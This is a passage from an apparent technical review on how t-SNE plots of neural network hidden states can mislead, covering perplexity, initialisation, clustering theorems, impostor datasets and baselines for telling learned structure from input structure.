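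t-SNE usually starts the points at random positions very close together, so all six ordered pairs of A, B and C have a $q_{ij}$ of about $1/6=0.167$. A and B attract because their $p_{ij}$ of 0.318 is higher than this, while B and C repel because theirs is only 0.016. A and C barely attract or repel at first.

Van der Maaten and Hinton added a step called early exaggeration. For the first 50 of their 1,000 iterations, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4. The $q_{ij}$ still sum to 1, so they cannot match values that sum to 4, and the strongest affinities dominate. In the example, A and C now also attract each other, while B and C still repel. With many points, neighbours quickly collapse into tight clumps with empty space between them, and the clumps can move past each other before the finer arrangement begins. Many current programs use a factor of 12 for the first 250 iterations.

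They also added momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next. With step size $\eta$ and momentum $\alpha$, the update is

$$Y^{(t)}=Y^{(t-1)}-\eta\frac{\partial C}{\partial Y}+\alpha\,(Y^{(t-1)}-Y^{(t-2)}).$$

Stopping this process too soon leaves artifacts in the plot. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on simple data of known shape. When they stopped runs on two well-separated clusters after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, with a perplexity of 30, some of the clusters looked like lines or single points. The layout was stable by step 5,000, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every data set.

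### Axes, sizes and gaps

The cost depends only on the distances between points in the plot, so rotating or mirroring the plot leaves it unchanged, and the horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning. In a PCA plot, each axis is a direction in the hidden space, and a researcher can compute the position of a new hidden vector along it. t-SNE produces positions but no formula for computing them, so adding new data to a plot is not straightforward, as De Bodt and colleagues note. A researcher who wants to see where a new sentence would fall has to rerun the algorithm or use an approximation.

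Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because the width $\sigma_i$ adapts to the local density. Wattenberg and colleagues generated two clusters in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. The data were already two-dimensional, so the distortion did not come from reducing the number of dimensions. If a plot of hidden states shows English and Hindi sentences as equally large clusters, the English states might still be ten times as spread out as the Hindi ones.

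The same effect appears when one group lies inside another. Wattenberg and colleagues drew two sets of 75 points around the same centre in 50 dimensions, one of them 50 times tighter than the other. At perplexity 30, the plot correctly placed the tight set inside the loose one but made the tight set look much too large. At perplexity 50, the outer set became a ring, because its points are all about equally far from the inner set. Someone who saw only this plot could easily conclude that the outer points lie along a closed curve.

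Gaps between clusters are harder to interpret, because their reliability depends on the perplexity and the number of points. Suppose a vector's close neighbours are about 1 unit away, $2\sigma_i^2=1$, and two other clusters are 10 and 50 units away. Points in those clusters get weights of about $e^{-100}$ and $e^{-2500}$. Both are effectively zero, so the affinities contain no usable information about which cluster is nearer.

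Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether t-SNE plots show the spacing between clusters, using three clusters of 50 points with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexities below 50 the clusters looked equally far apart, and at 50 the plot showed the spacing well. This is probably because each point has only 49 other points in its cluster, which can supply a perplexity of at most 49, so at 50 the bell curve has to widen until it reaches the other clusters. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried, up to 100, showed the spacing correctly. A perplexity that suits a small sample of hidden states may therefore fail on a larger sample from the same model.

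t-SNE can also make groups easier to tell apart than they were in the original data. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 6,000 images of handwritten digits, using a variant that computes affinities from random walks through all 60,000 images in the collection. They then classified each digit by its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two plotted coordinates. The difference is small, but it means that a clean separation in the plot does not guarantee an equally clean one in the original space.

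### Clumps in pure noise

t-SNE can show groups in data that has none. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. The t-SNE plot showed distinct clumps at perplexity 2, but a fairly even spread of points at perplexity 30.

In such data, all points are almost equally far apart. If each coordinate has variance 1, the distance between two points is typically about 14, with a standard deviation of about 1. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, and a perplexity of 2 puts most of its affinity on the nearest few. t-SNE then pulls these chance neighbours together and pushes everything else away. At perplexity 30, each point is attracted to many more others, so accidental differences in distance matter less.

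Mistaking random clumps for structure is a serious risk with hidden states, because researchers often adjust the perplexity until the plot looks informative. Wattenberg and colleagues warn that someone looking for structure this way might take the perplexity-2 plot for a success. Colouring the points by a known feature offers some protection, since random clumps should contain all the colours, but naming the clumps after looking at them offers none.

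A high perplexity has drawbacks too. *Preserving global structure*, a guide to the widely used t-SNE program openTSNE, describes a trade-off in which low values favour local structure and high values favour global structure, and shows the same data at perplexities of 30 and 500. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend looking at several perplexities. A group that appears at 10, 30 and 100 is more credible than one that appears only at 2, although all the plots could still share a distortion.

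### Starting from PCA positions

The t-SNE cost function can have many local minima, arrangements of the points that no small movement improves. The starting positions determine which one the algorithm reaches. Van der Maaten and Hinton called this a major weakness, but they did not think it was reason enough to reject t-SNE, because the quality of their plots varied little from run to run.

Wattenberg and colleagues found that the variation between runs depends on the data and the perplexity. They ran t-SNE five times at each perplexity on points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. At perplexity 2, two runs produced a circle and three broke the loop in different places. At perplexity 50, all five runs looked the same apart from rotations and reflections.

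Like low perplexity, a random start can cause such failures. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) ran t-SNE with default settings on 7,000 points from a circle with very slight noise. The plot showed a knot when the points started at random positions and a circle when they started at their PCA positions. Attraction between neighbours can keep the points within a stretch of the circle in order, but it has little effect on how the stretches are arranged.

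They then compared the two starts on large single-cell datasets. To test accuracy, they correlated the distances between points in the plot with the original distances. To test repeatability, they plotted random subsets of 200,000 cells and correlated the coordinates with those in the full plot.

| Cells | Accuracy, random start | Accuracy, PCA start | Repeatability, random start | Repeatability, PCA start |
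|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone marrow | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Human T cells | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Mouse cell atlas | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Initializing t-SNE with PCA improved every number. But on the mouse cell atlas, the plots agreed with each other at 0.92 while their distances matched the original ones at only 0.28, so getting the same plot twice is weak evidence that its large-scale layout is right.

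Starting from PCA changes only where the search begins, not the loss function or the affinities. Kobak and Linderman recommend an informative start as the default, and openTSNE uses PCA. It shrinks the PCA positions to a standard deviation of 0.0001, so the points still start close together and can rearrange freely.

Initialising t-SNE with PCA also carries over PCA's problems with hidden states. If extreme first-token vectors dominate the first axis, the other tokens start almost on top of each other. t-SNE can still bring neighbours together, but the starting positions give little information about how to arrange groups of ordinary tokens. It is therefore worth removing the extreme vectors before t-SNE as well.

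### Reducing with PCA first

Researchers often also use PCA to shorten the vectors before t-SNE computes affinities. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced all their data to 30 dimensions, which sped up the distance calculations and suppressed some noise. About 50 dimensions is now common. De Bodt and colleagues, for example, reduced measurements of tens of thousands of genes to 50 components before plotting them.

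Reducing the hidden vectors with PCA before running t-SNE changes the affinities, unlike the choice of starting positions. Each squared distance loses the part that lies in the dropped directions, so two hidden vectors that differ only in those directions become identical, and t-SNE cannot separate them. A reduction to 50 dimensions loses much less than a two-dimensional PCA plot does. In the tense example, it would keep all three directions.

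Whether 50 dimensions are enough depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that models like Llama-3-8B needed hundreds of components to explain at least half the variance in their hidden states, so reducing them to 50 would discard more than half of it. Some of the discarded variance may be noise, but some may come from a feature with small, consistent differences. A simple check is to compare plots made with 50 components, 200 components and the full vectors.

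Reducing the vectors with PCA before running t-SNE can also help. Suppose each hidden vector has some noise in a direction that no other vector shares. This noise adds about the same constant to every squared distance, and if t-SNE receives the full vectors, such a shift leaves the affinities unchanged. PCA drops most of these noise directions, so the exact invariance no longer holds. However, Bergam and colleagues found that data sets with very different degrees of clustering could produce similar plots even after PCA.

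### Three enlarged regions

In 2014, Cho and colleagues used Barnes-Hut-SNE to plot their neural translation model's 1,000-number encoder summaries of English phrases of four or more words. Barnes-Hut-SNE is a faster, approximate version of t-SNE. One panel shows 5,000 randomly selected phrases, and three others enlarge parts of it.

According to the paper, most phrases in one enlarged part of the plot are about lengths of time, those in another are about countries or regions, and those in the third have similar syntax. The paper concludes that the model captures both the semantic and the syntactic structure of phrases. An appendix is meant to show the same plot at a larger size, but its caption gives 1,000 points instead of 5,000. The paper does not report the perplexity or the number of runs.

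This use of t-SNE is sensible in one respect. The enlarged panels show which phrases are next to each other, and t-SNE is designed mainly to preserve neighbourhoods. The conclusion does not depend on the distance between the time phrases and the country phrases, or on the size of either group. The phrases are also legible, so readers can judge their similarity without relying on colours.

Cho and colleagues picked the 5,000 phrases at random but give no rule for picking the three regions. The panels therefore show that some coherent regions exist, but give almost no information about how common they are. Suppose the plot divides into 100 regions of about 50 phrases each. Someone looking through it could find three good examples even if only five regions had a recognisable theme, and the panels would look just as convincing as if 95 did.

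The same three panels would be far stronger evidence that coherent regions are common if the regions had been drawn at random. If only five of 100 regions had a theme, the chance of drawing three of those five would be about 1 in 16,000.

Labelling the regions gives researchers further freedom. Cho and colleagues described each region after seeing its phrases, rather than choosing a feature in advance and colouring the points by it. A region could count as a success if its phrases were alike in meaning or syntax, and with enough possible themes, people can find one in many small sets of phrases. Phrases about time probably also share words such as "days" and "years", so the panel alone cannot show whether the model groups them by meaning or by wording.

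A better test would use the original 1,000-number vectors instead of the plot. A researcher could draw 100 phrases at random and find the ten nearest neighbours of each among those vectors. Judges could then compare each list of neighbours with a list of ten random phrases, without knowing which is which, and decide which list belongs with the original phrase. The share of correct choices would show how often the encoder places similar phrases together, and it would not depend on the perplexity, the starting positions or the choice of regions.

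## Whether visible clusters exist in the full hidden space

Checking whether a group in a t-SNE plot is real requires the original vectors. "Real" can mean three things: the vectors fall into groups with gaps between them, the groups lie far apart relative to their own width, or the groups match the labels. Papers tend to report these as a single finding, but each needs its own measure, and a set of hidden states can have one property without another.

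### Gaps, separation and labels

A cluster in the full hidden space is a set of vectors that are closer to each other than to the vectors outside the set. The silhouette score measures how much closer. For a vector $x_i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}},$$

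and the score of the whole grouping is the average over all vectors. A score near 1 means tight groups that are far apart. At 0, a vector is as far from its own group as from the next one, and a negative score means that it is closer to the other group. If every vector is 1 unit from the rest of its group and 2 units from the other group, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares a clustering with known labels. An algorithm first divides the vectors into clusters without seeing the labels. Let $S$ be the number of pairs of vectors that share both a cluster and a label, $A$ the number that share a cluster, $B$ the number that share a label, and $T$ the number of all pairs. Shuffling the labels at random would make $S$ equal to $E=AB/T$ on average. The index is

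$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E},$$

so chance agreement gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1, or 100%. Suppose an algorithm sorts three English and three Hindi sentences into two clusters and puts one Hindi sentence with the English ones. Then $S=4$, $A=7$, $B=6$ and $T=15$, so $E=2.8$ and the ARI is 1.2/3.7, or 32%. Five of the six sentences are in the right place, but with so few sentences chance alone would produce much of that agreement.

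Neither the ARI nor the average silhouette can establish a gap between clusters. Suppose the hidden vectors are evenly spaced along a line, with English sentences on the left half and Hindi ones on the right. The k-means algorithm, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, cuts the line in the middle when $k=2$. The ARI is then 100% and the average silhouette is about 0.63, even though the line has no gap.

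In high dimensions the silhouette can err the other way and be close to zero for well-separated groups. For example, two round Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions might have variance 1 in every coordinate and centres 10 units apart. Along the line through the centres, each group has a standard deviation of 1, so a flat boundary separates the groups almost perfectly. But the other 1,999 directions add so much distance that two vectors are about 63.2 units apart within a group and 64.0 between groups, which gives a silhouette of about 0.01. A low silhouette therefore means that the gap between groups is small compared with the other variation, as the difference in tense was compared with length and topic in the PCA example.

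### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems support the common belief that t-SNE finds clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies the affinities. They assume that any two vectors in the same cluster of size $m$ have

$$p_{ij}\ge\frac{1}{10\,n\,m}.$$

If every vector spread its affinity evenly over its own cluster, $p_{ij}$ would be about $1/(nm)$, so the condition requires each pair within a cluster to have at least a tenth of that affinity. Under this condition, the points of each cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball, whose size depends on how much affinity they have with points in other clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger did not prove that the balls stay apart, but they considered it extremely unlikely that two would end up at the same centre after a random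 start.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved the missing part for data that meets stricter conditions. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its points in the plot are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside the cluster. Each cluster in the data must have a scale $b$ such that all squared distances within the cluster are at least $b/(1+\gamma)$ and every vector has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$. Squared distances between two clusters must be at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger $b$. If no cluster is too small, early exaggeration makes every cluster fully visible with high probability.

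These clusters need not be far apart. With $\gamma=0.1$ and 1,000 vectors, the factor $1+\gamma\log n$ is 1.69, so distances between clusters need only be 1.3 times the typical distance within one. For round Gaussian groups in $d$ dimensions, the theorem requires centres about $d^{1/4}$ apart, up to logarithmic factors, while each group has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. In 4,096 dimensions, these are 8 and 64. t-SNE can therefore separate groups whose centres are close together compared with their width, while a random linear projection to two dimensions would merge them.

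Both theorems show that clusters in the data will appear in the plot. Someone looking at a plot needs to infer the reverse, that clusters in the plot exist in the data, and neither theorem supports this in general. The theory also lets the exaggeration factor grow in proportion to the number of points, whereas in practice it stays at about 12, as Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*. Linderman and Steinerberger calculated that the standard settings still satisfy their theorem up to roughly 20,000 points, which covers many plots of hidden states. But both theorems describe the layout at the end of early exaggeration, and in Li and Mossel's experiments the layout changed considerably after that.

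Real data rarely meets these theorems' conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked the conditions on several datasets with known clusters. At perplexity 30, 48% of the same-cluster pairs in a collection of handwritten digits had affinities below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum, as did 92% of the same-cluster pairs in a dataset of two crescent-shaped clusters. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed on every dataset at every $\gamma$ they tried. The low perplexity helps explain these low affinities, because a vector with about 30 effective neighbours has almost no affinity to vectors on the far side of a cluster of several hundred. t-SNE still often shows clusters in such data, but the theorems do not explain why.

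### Clusters that t-SNE misses

Yang and colleagues also found five datasets, ranging from 58,000 to 11 million points, on which t-SNE failed outright. When they sorted each table of affinities by cluster, large affinities were much denser within clusters than between them, so t-SNE's input contained the cluster information. But the plots looked like a ball, a tangle or a diamond made of many small pieces.

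On the three smallest datasets, changing the perplexity from 10 to 150 did not make the clusters easier to see. Better optimisation algorithms mostly reached a lower cost, but they did not make the clusters clearer either. Another method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, even though its layouts had a higher t-SNE cost. The lowest-cost plot from many t-SNE runs is therefore not necessarily the one that shows clusters best.

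Li and Mossel proved an extreme version of this. If all the original vectors are equally far apart, all their affinities are equal. Putting every point on the same spot matches them exactly, because all the $q_{ij}$ are then equal too. For more than three points in a plane, this useless plot is the only one with the lowest possible cost. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly equidistant, and Li and Mossel proved that, with fixed widths $\sigma_i$, the lowest-cost layout of a large sample of them also lies in a tiny region.

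A t-SNE plot of hidden states that shows no groups is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. But most such plots have a few thousand points, so a perplexity of 30 covers a larger share of each group than it did in Yang and colleagues' data, and t-SNE probably misses real groups less often.

### The same plot from weaker clusters

Bergam and colleagues studied the inference from plot to data. Their main tool is the property from the previous section that t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. For a general proof, write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between two vectors and add $C$ to each squared distance:

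$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}
=p_{j|i}.$$

This holds for every width $\sigma_i$, so matching the chosen perplexity gives the same widths for both datasets. The loss of a layout depends on the data only through these affinities, so each layout has the same loss for both datasets.

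Suppose hidden states form two groups, with a squared distance of 1 between any two states in the same group and 4 between states in different groups. Adding 100 has these effects:

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 4 | 104 |
| Ratio of the distances | 2 | 1.015 |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| t-SNE affinities | unchanged | unchanged |

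Bergam and colleagues use this to build what they call an impostor dataset. They compute all the squared distances, shrink them so that the largest equals a small number $\epsilon$, and add 1 to each. A standard procedure then finds vectors with exactly these distances. Every squared distance in the impostor lies between 1 and $1+\epsilon$, so its vectors are all almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset and any fraction, there is an impostor whose silhouette is that fraction of the original's. The original and the impostor have the same set of possible final t-SNE layouts at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can therefore come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0.

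A test of the method used 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the real cells and of the impostor dataset were nearly indistinguishable. A table of the original distances between the real cells had clear blocks for the different kinds of cell, but the blocks in the impostor dataset's table were faint.

The impostor's groups still exist, however. One way to add $C$ to every squared distance is to give each vector its own new coordinate, set to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that vector and zero for all the others. The old coordinates and any gaps in them stay the same, so the groups become weak only relative to the new distances. Bergam and colleagues' theorem is therefore about how strongly groups are separated. It does not by itself show that t-SNE creates groups from nothing, although t-SNE can do this in pure noise at a low perplexity.

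The same change would affect PCA differently. The added coordinates raise the variance along every principal direction by the same amount, so a PCA plot of the impostor would show the original pattern with its axes stretched. But the share of variance explained by the two plotted components would fall towards $2/(n-1)$, or 0.2% for 1,000 vectors. From this number, which t-SNE doesn't provide, a reader could tell that the groups account for very little of the variation.

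Ignoring the constant helps if the extra distance is random noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But if the extra distance reflects real differences between sentences, ignoring it makes two slightly different kinds of sentence look sharply separated in the plot. Readers cannot tell from the plot which is the case.

Near-equal distances also make t-SNE unstable. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the distances by about 1% in several carefully chosen ways, which gave plots with very different shapes. Bergam and colleagues also proved that suitable tiny changes can produce any layout t-SNE can produce. Since distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, a histogram of the distances between hidden states is worth checking before trusting a plot.

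### One added point

Adding a single vector can also hide real groups in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two groups disappeared from the plot. The PCA plot hardly changed.

The reason is the geometry of high dimensions. If each coordinate has variance 1, two points in the same group are about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 units from the group's centre. When the two groups are close together, the overall mean is only slightly farther away than that centre. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and much of their affinity shifts to it from their own group. The effect is strongest at low perplexities. At perplexity 1, all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour, which for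 most points is the added one. Bergam and colleagues saw the same damage with 5,000 points.

They repeated the test on hidden vectors from RoBERTa, a transformer language model, which turned 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They added 220 points, each a mixture of a cluster centre and ten random articles. These points connected articles on different topics and halved the plotted articles' silhouette score by topic. Adding 1,100 points far from all the articles did not degrade the topic clusters.

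A researcher might accidentally add a point that distorts a t-SNE plot. For example, plotting the average hidden state alongside the individual ones adds a point exactly where it does the most harm. Running t-SNE without averages is safer.

### Outliers that look ordinary

The 1,100 distant points did little damage because t-SNE pulls outliers towards the rest of the data. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier looks by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They proved that in any final t-SNE layout with many points, this ratio is at most about 3.27, however far the original vector is from the others. The ratio is limited because the averaged affinities pull on every outlier. In practice, it seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

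They also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of which were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the others, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. For language models, this means the extremely long first-token vectors, which dominate a PCA plot, may look unremarkable in a t-SNE plot.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists who measure gene activity in individual cells have argued over whether t-SNE plots are worth making. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the proportion of cells in the two lists combined that appear in only one of them. For t-SNE and UMAP, the average distance was consistently above 0.7, and a distance of 0.7 means that the lists share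 about 14 of their 30 neighbours. The plots also distorted which cell types were closest to each other, with rankings that correlated with the original ones at 0.4 or less.

Chari and Pachter then built a method that forces data into an arbitrary outline, such as an elephant. On their two measures of how well a plot preserves distances, the elephant plot scored about as well as or better than t-SNE and UMAP plots. They concluded that such plots do more harm than good in exploratory work.

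Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measures depend on distances, which t-SNE does not try to preserve. They predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the plot. The predictions were correct for more than 90% of cells with t-SNE and UMAP, but for less than 62% with PCA or the elephant-shaped plot. t-SNE and UMAP also preserved over 15% of the original nearest neighbours, compared with under 5% for the other two.

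No method preserved as much as 40% of the neighbours, so this part of Chari and Pachter's criticism holds. But the new neighbours are mostly cells of the same type from the same region of the data. The cell types had come from clustering, which could favour methods that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

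The defence by Lause and colleagues gives good reason to think that t-SNE can group points by type. It is weaker evidence that gaps exist between the types, because a point's neighbours would predict its type equally well if the types lay along an unbroken line. Lause and colleagues also found that the silhouette was much higher in the t-SNE plots than in the original data. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide to cell types, but the same result would be expected if t-SNE exaggerates separation. In either case, a silhouette computed from plotted coordinates does not measure how well separated the hidden states are.

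De Bodt and colleagues take a similar position in a review that came out of a 2024 Dagstuhl seminar and shares an author with the defence. They compare the plots to microscopes, which can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In one example, a language model had turned 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors. The t-SNE and UMAP plots showed many clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics, while the PCA plot, which explained under 7% of the variance, was a blur.

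Plots can also exaggerate the gap between clusters. In the review's example from human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two clusters. A sentence that mixes English and Hindi could likewise appear inside one language's cluster.

Defenders and critics of these plots largely agree that a plot alone does not establish that hidden states form groups. Among the defenders, Lause and colleagues want any insight from a plot tested on the original data by other means, and de Bodt and colleagues write that a plot should not support "definitive scientific statements about the data". Verma, a critic who worked with Bergam on the impostor datasets, writes in *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* that t-SNE is "remarkably effective" at showing clusters but can also show them where there are none.

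### Checks on the original vectors

The simplest check is to compute the silhouette score in the full hidden space, using the feature's values as groups. Computing it again with shuffled labels gives a baseline, which is needed because even a score of 0.01 can reflect a clear difference between groups in thousands of dimensions. Extreme first-token vectors should be removed before computing either score, since they can dominate the average distances.

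A researcher can look for a gap between two groups by projecting the vectors onto the line through the two group means and drawing a histogram. As with any linear projection, a gap on that line is also a gap in the full hidden space. The line must be computed from one half of the data and the histogram drawn from the other, because otherwise gaps appear even in noise. With 400 random vectors in 2,000 dimensions and random labels, the two groups would appear about 4.5 standard deviations apart. This false gap disappears in held-out data. The earlier pair of Gaussian groups, with centres 10 units apart, would still be about 8.5 standard deviations apart there if the line were computed from 100 vectors of each group.

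Clustering tests whether the groups emerge without the labels. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering the two plotted coordinates, because the clusters would reflect the plot's distortions. The algorithm should run on the full vectors, or on enough principal components to keep most of the variance. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) then measures how well the clusters match the labels, and the next section reports ARI values for a trained encoder-decoder. K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even from a single cloud, so it helps to also run it on random vectors with the same covariance and compare the silhouette scores.

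The share of preserved neighbours measures how far to trust the plot. It is the share of each hidden state's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its ten nearest in the plot. With 1,000 points, a random layout would preserve about 1%, so a plot that preserves 15% contains real information even though most of the neighbours are wrong. Software can help locate the regions where the plot is unreliable. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes one such tool, which also helps choose t-SNE settings, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes another that displays the distortion interactively.

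Repeating t-SNE with several random seeds and perplexities guards against accidents of a single run. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, give a theoretical reason for doing so. For data that looks the same in every direction from its centre, they construct infinitely many layouts at which the gradient is zero, some of which contain spurious clusters. The result depends on two conjectures, and the algorithm may not settle in all of these layouts, but a cluster that appears with only one seed is suspect. Even so, repeated plots would not reveal that the groups in an impostor dataset are weak.

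The most direct check is to find a state's nearest neighbours in the full hidden space and read the sentences they come from. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) is a tool for this, and a successor to LSTMVis for encoder-decoder models. It stores the hidden states for 50,000 training sentences. When a user selects an encoder or decoder state, the tool uses the original vectors to find the twenty closest stored states and lists their sentences, with the matching word highlighted in each. A projection such as t-SNE appears next to the list, so the user can compare the two.

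In one case, a German-to-English model failed to translate "dunkel" (dark). The neighbours of the encoder state for the word were mostly other uses of "dunkel", which suggested that the encoder was not at fault. The decoder states at "gets" and "streets" were close together in the projection, and their neighbour lists also overlapped.

The neighbour lists can explain why colours mix in a plot. A smaller model reads written dates one letter at a time and converts them to numbers. After it had read the "Ma" in "May", the nearest neighbours of the encoder's state were split almost equally between examples of "May" and "March", because the model had not yet read the letter that distinguishes the two months. In a plot coloured by month, this mixing could be mistaken for a failure to encode the month.

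The tool ranks neighbours by dot product, which favours long vectors. With a transformer, a few extreme vectors could appear in many lists, so it is better to remove them or to rank by Euclidean distance, which t-SNE uses. Neighbour lists, like the plots, can't distinguish the impostor from the original data. The impostor keeps the order of every vector's neighbours, so its lists would be identical to the original ones, and telling the two apart would require comparing the distances.

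## Whether the model learned the grouping or the input already had it

Groups that exist in the full hidden space may not come from training. They may come from the input, as with the English and Hindi sentences mentioned earlier, or from the network's design, which can produce groups even before training.

### Two baselines

The raw-input baseline replaces each hidden vector in the table with the input the model had read by that point, then computes the same score, such as the ARI or the silhouette. Sensor readings are already numbers, while text can be represented by each sentence's token counts or the average of its layer-0 embeddings. These embeddings are themselves learned, so comparing against them shows only what the later layers add. The input should also span as much of the sequence as the hidden state does, because one sensor reading is a poor match for a state that depends on fifty.

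The untrained-network baseline keeps the model's design but draws new random weights from the distribution that training started from. The researcher runs the same inputs through this network, takes the states from the same layer and position, and repeats this with several random seeds. Let $s$ be the score, $H$ the trained model's states, $X$ the inputs and $H_r$ the untrained states for seed $r$. The part of the score that neither baseline explains is

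$$s(H)-\max\Big\{s(X),\ \tfrac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}s(H_r)\Big\}.$$

Plotting the untrained states next to the trained ones is useful, but judging the two plots by eye is risky. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes the t-SNE plot of its untrained image network as having no visible structure. Yet about 62% of the points in that plot had a nearest neighbour of the same class, compared with 78% after training. If the test set had equal numbers of cats and cars, chance would give 50%, and random weights would account for 12 of the 28 percentage points by which the trained network beat chance.

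### Why untrained recurrent networks form clusters

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, explained why a recurrent network can have clusters before any training. Take the simple update $h_t=g(Wh_{t-1}+Vx_t)$ and feed the same element $x_t$ to two copies of the network in different states, $h_{t-1}$ and $h'_{t-1}$. The new states satisfy

$$\lVert h_t-h'_t\rVert\le c\,\lVert h_{t-1}-h'_{t-1}\rVert,$$

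where $c$ is the steepest slope of $g$ times the largest singular value of $W$. If $c$ is below 1, every shared element brings the two states closer. After $k$ shared elements, they are at most $c^k$ times as far apart as before. With $c=0.5$, three shared elements reduce the distance to an eighth or less. Sequences with the same recent elements therefore end up close together, and different recent elements can send the state to different regions.

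Kolen used a network with two hidden units and drew its weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The network's $g$ was the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, so $c$ is below 1 whenever the largest singular value of $W$ is below 4. This condition holds in at least 99.7% of such draws.

Kolen then ran the untrained network on every string of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a small set of rules that earlier researchers had used to train recurrent networks. Those researchers had attributed the clusters they found to training, but the untrained network's hidden states also clustered by grammar state. The last two symbols of a string determine its grammar state, so a network that groups strings by recent symbols also groups them by grammar state.

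Training can still sharpen such clusters. *On the relationship between RNN hidden state vectors and semantic structures* found that clustering recovers the states of simple formal languages, especially from well-trained networks. Clustering worked much less well for context-free languages, which allow nesting. Contraction would help less there because recent symbols are a poor guide to nesting depth.

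### Circles and ellipses

Su and Shlizerman (2019) report useful numbers on this question in *Clustering and Recognition of Spatiotemporal Features through Interpretable Embedding*. They trained encoder-decoders to continue a movement. The encoder reads 50 time steps, and the decoder predicts the next 50. Both use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but simpler, with a single state vector.

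PCA was applied to a single table containing the 50 encoder states and 50 decoder states from every series, with one state per row. This joint PCA puts the encoder and the decoder on the same axes. In the plots, each encoder path starts near the origin, because the initial state is zero, and ends where the decoder path begins.

The first model had 16 hidden units and learned to reproduce a circle and an ellipse. Its decoder paths for the two shapes separated during training. After 10 iterations, both paths converged to the same point. After 100, the two shapes shared one ellipse-like path, and by 1,000 each had its own.

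Kolen's contraction could explain the early plots. A decoder receives its own previous output as input, and at the start of training that output is barely related to the shape. Two copies of the decoder then get nearly the same input at every step, so their states converge. The encoder gets the real shape at every step, which keeps its states apart even with random weights.

A further test used one circle at two speeds, with 50 or 25 steps per turn. The decoder paths separated, although the two circles coincide in the plane. A fair raw-input baseline would use short windows of input, because two successive points are enough to tell the speeds apart and any recurrent network receives successive points. A baseline that used single points would show almost no difference between the speeds, which would make the separation look entirely learned.

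### Fifteen human movements

The second model had 1,024 hidden units and learned to predict 15 kinds of human movement, such as walking, eating and sitting, from recordings of body joints with 54 numbers per time step. Su and Shlizerman grouped the states with k-means and used the ARI to compare the clusters with the known movements. They did the same for the raw joint data, and for principal components of each.

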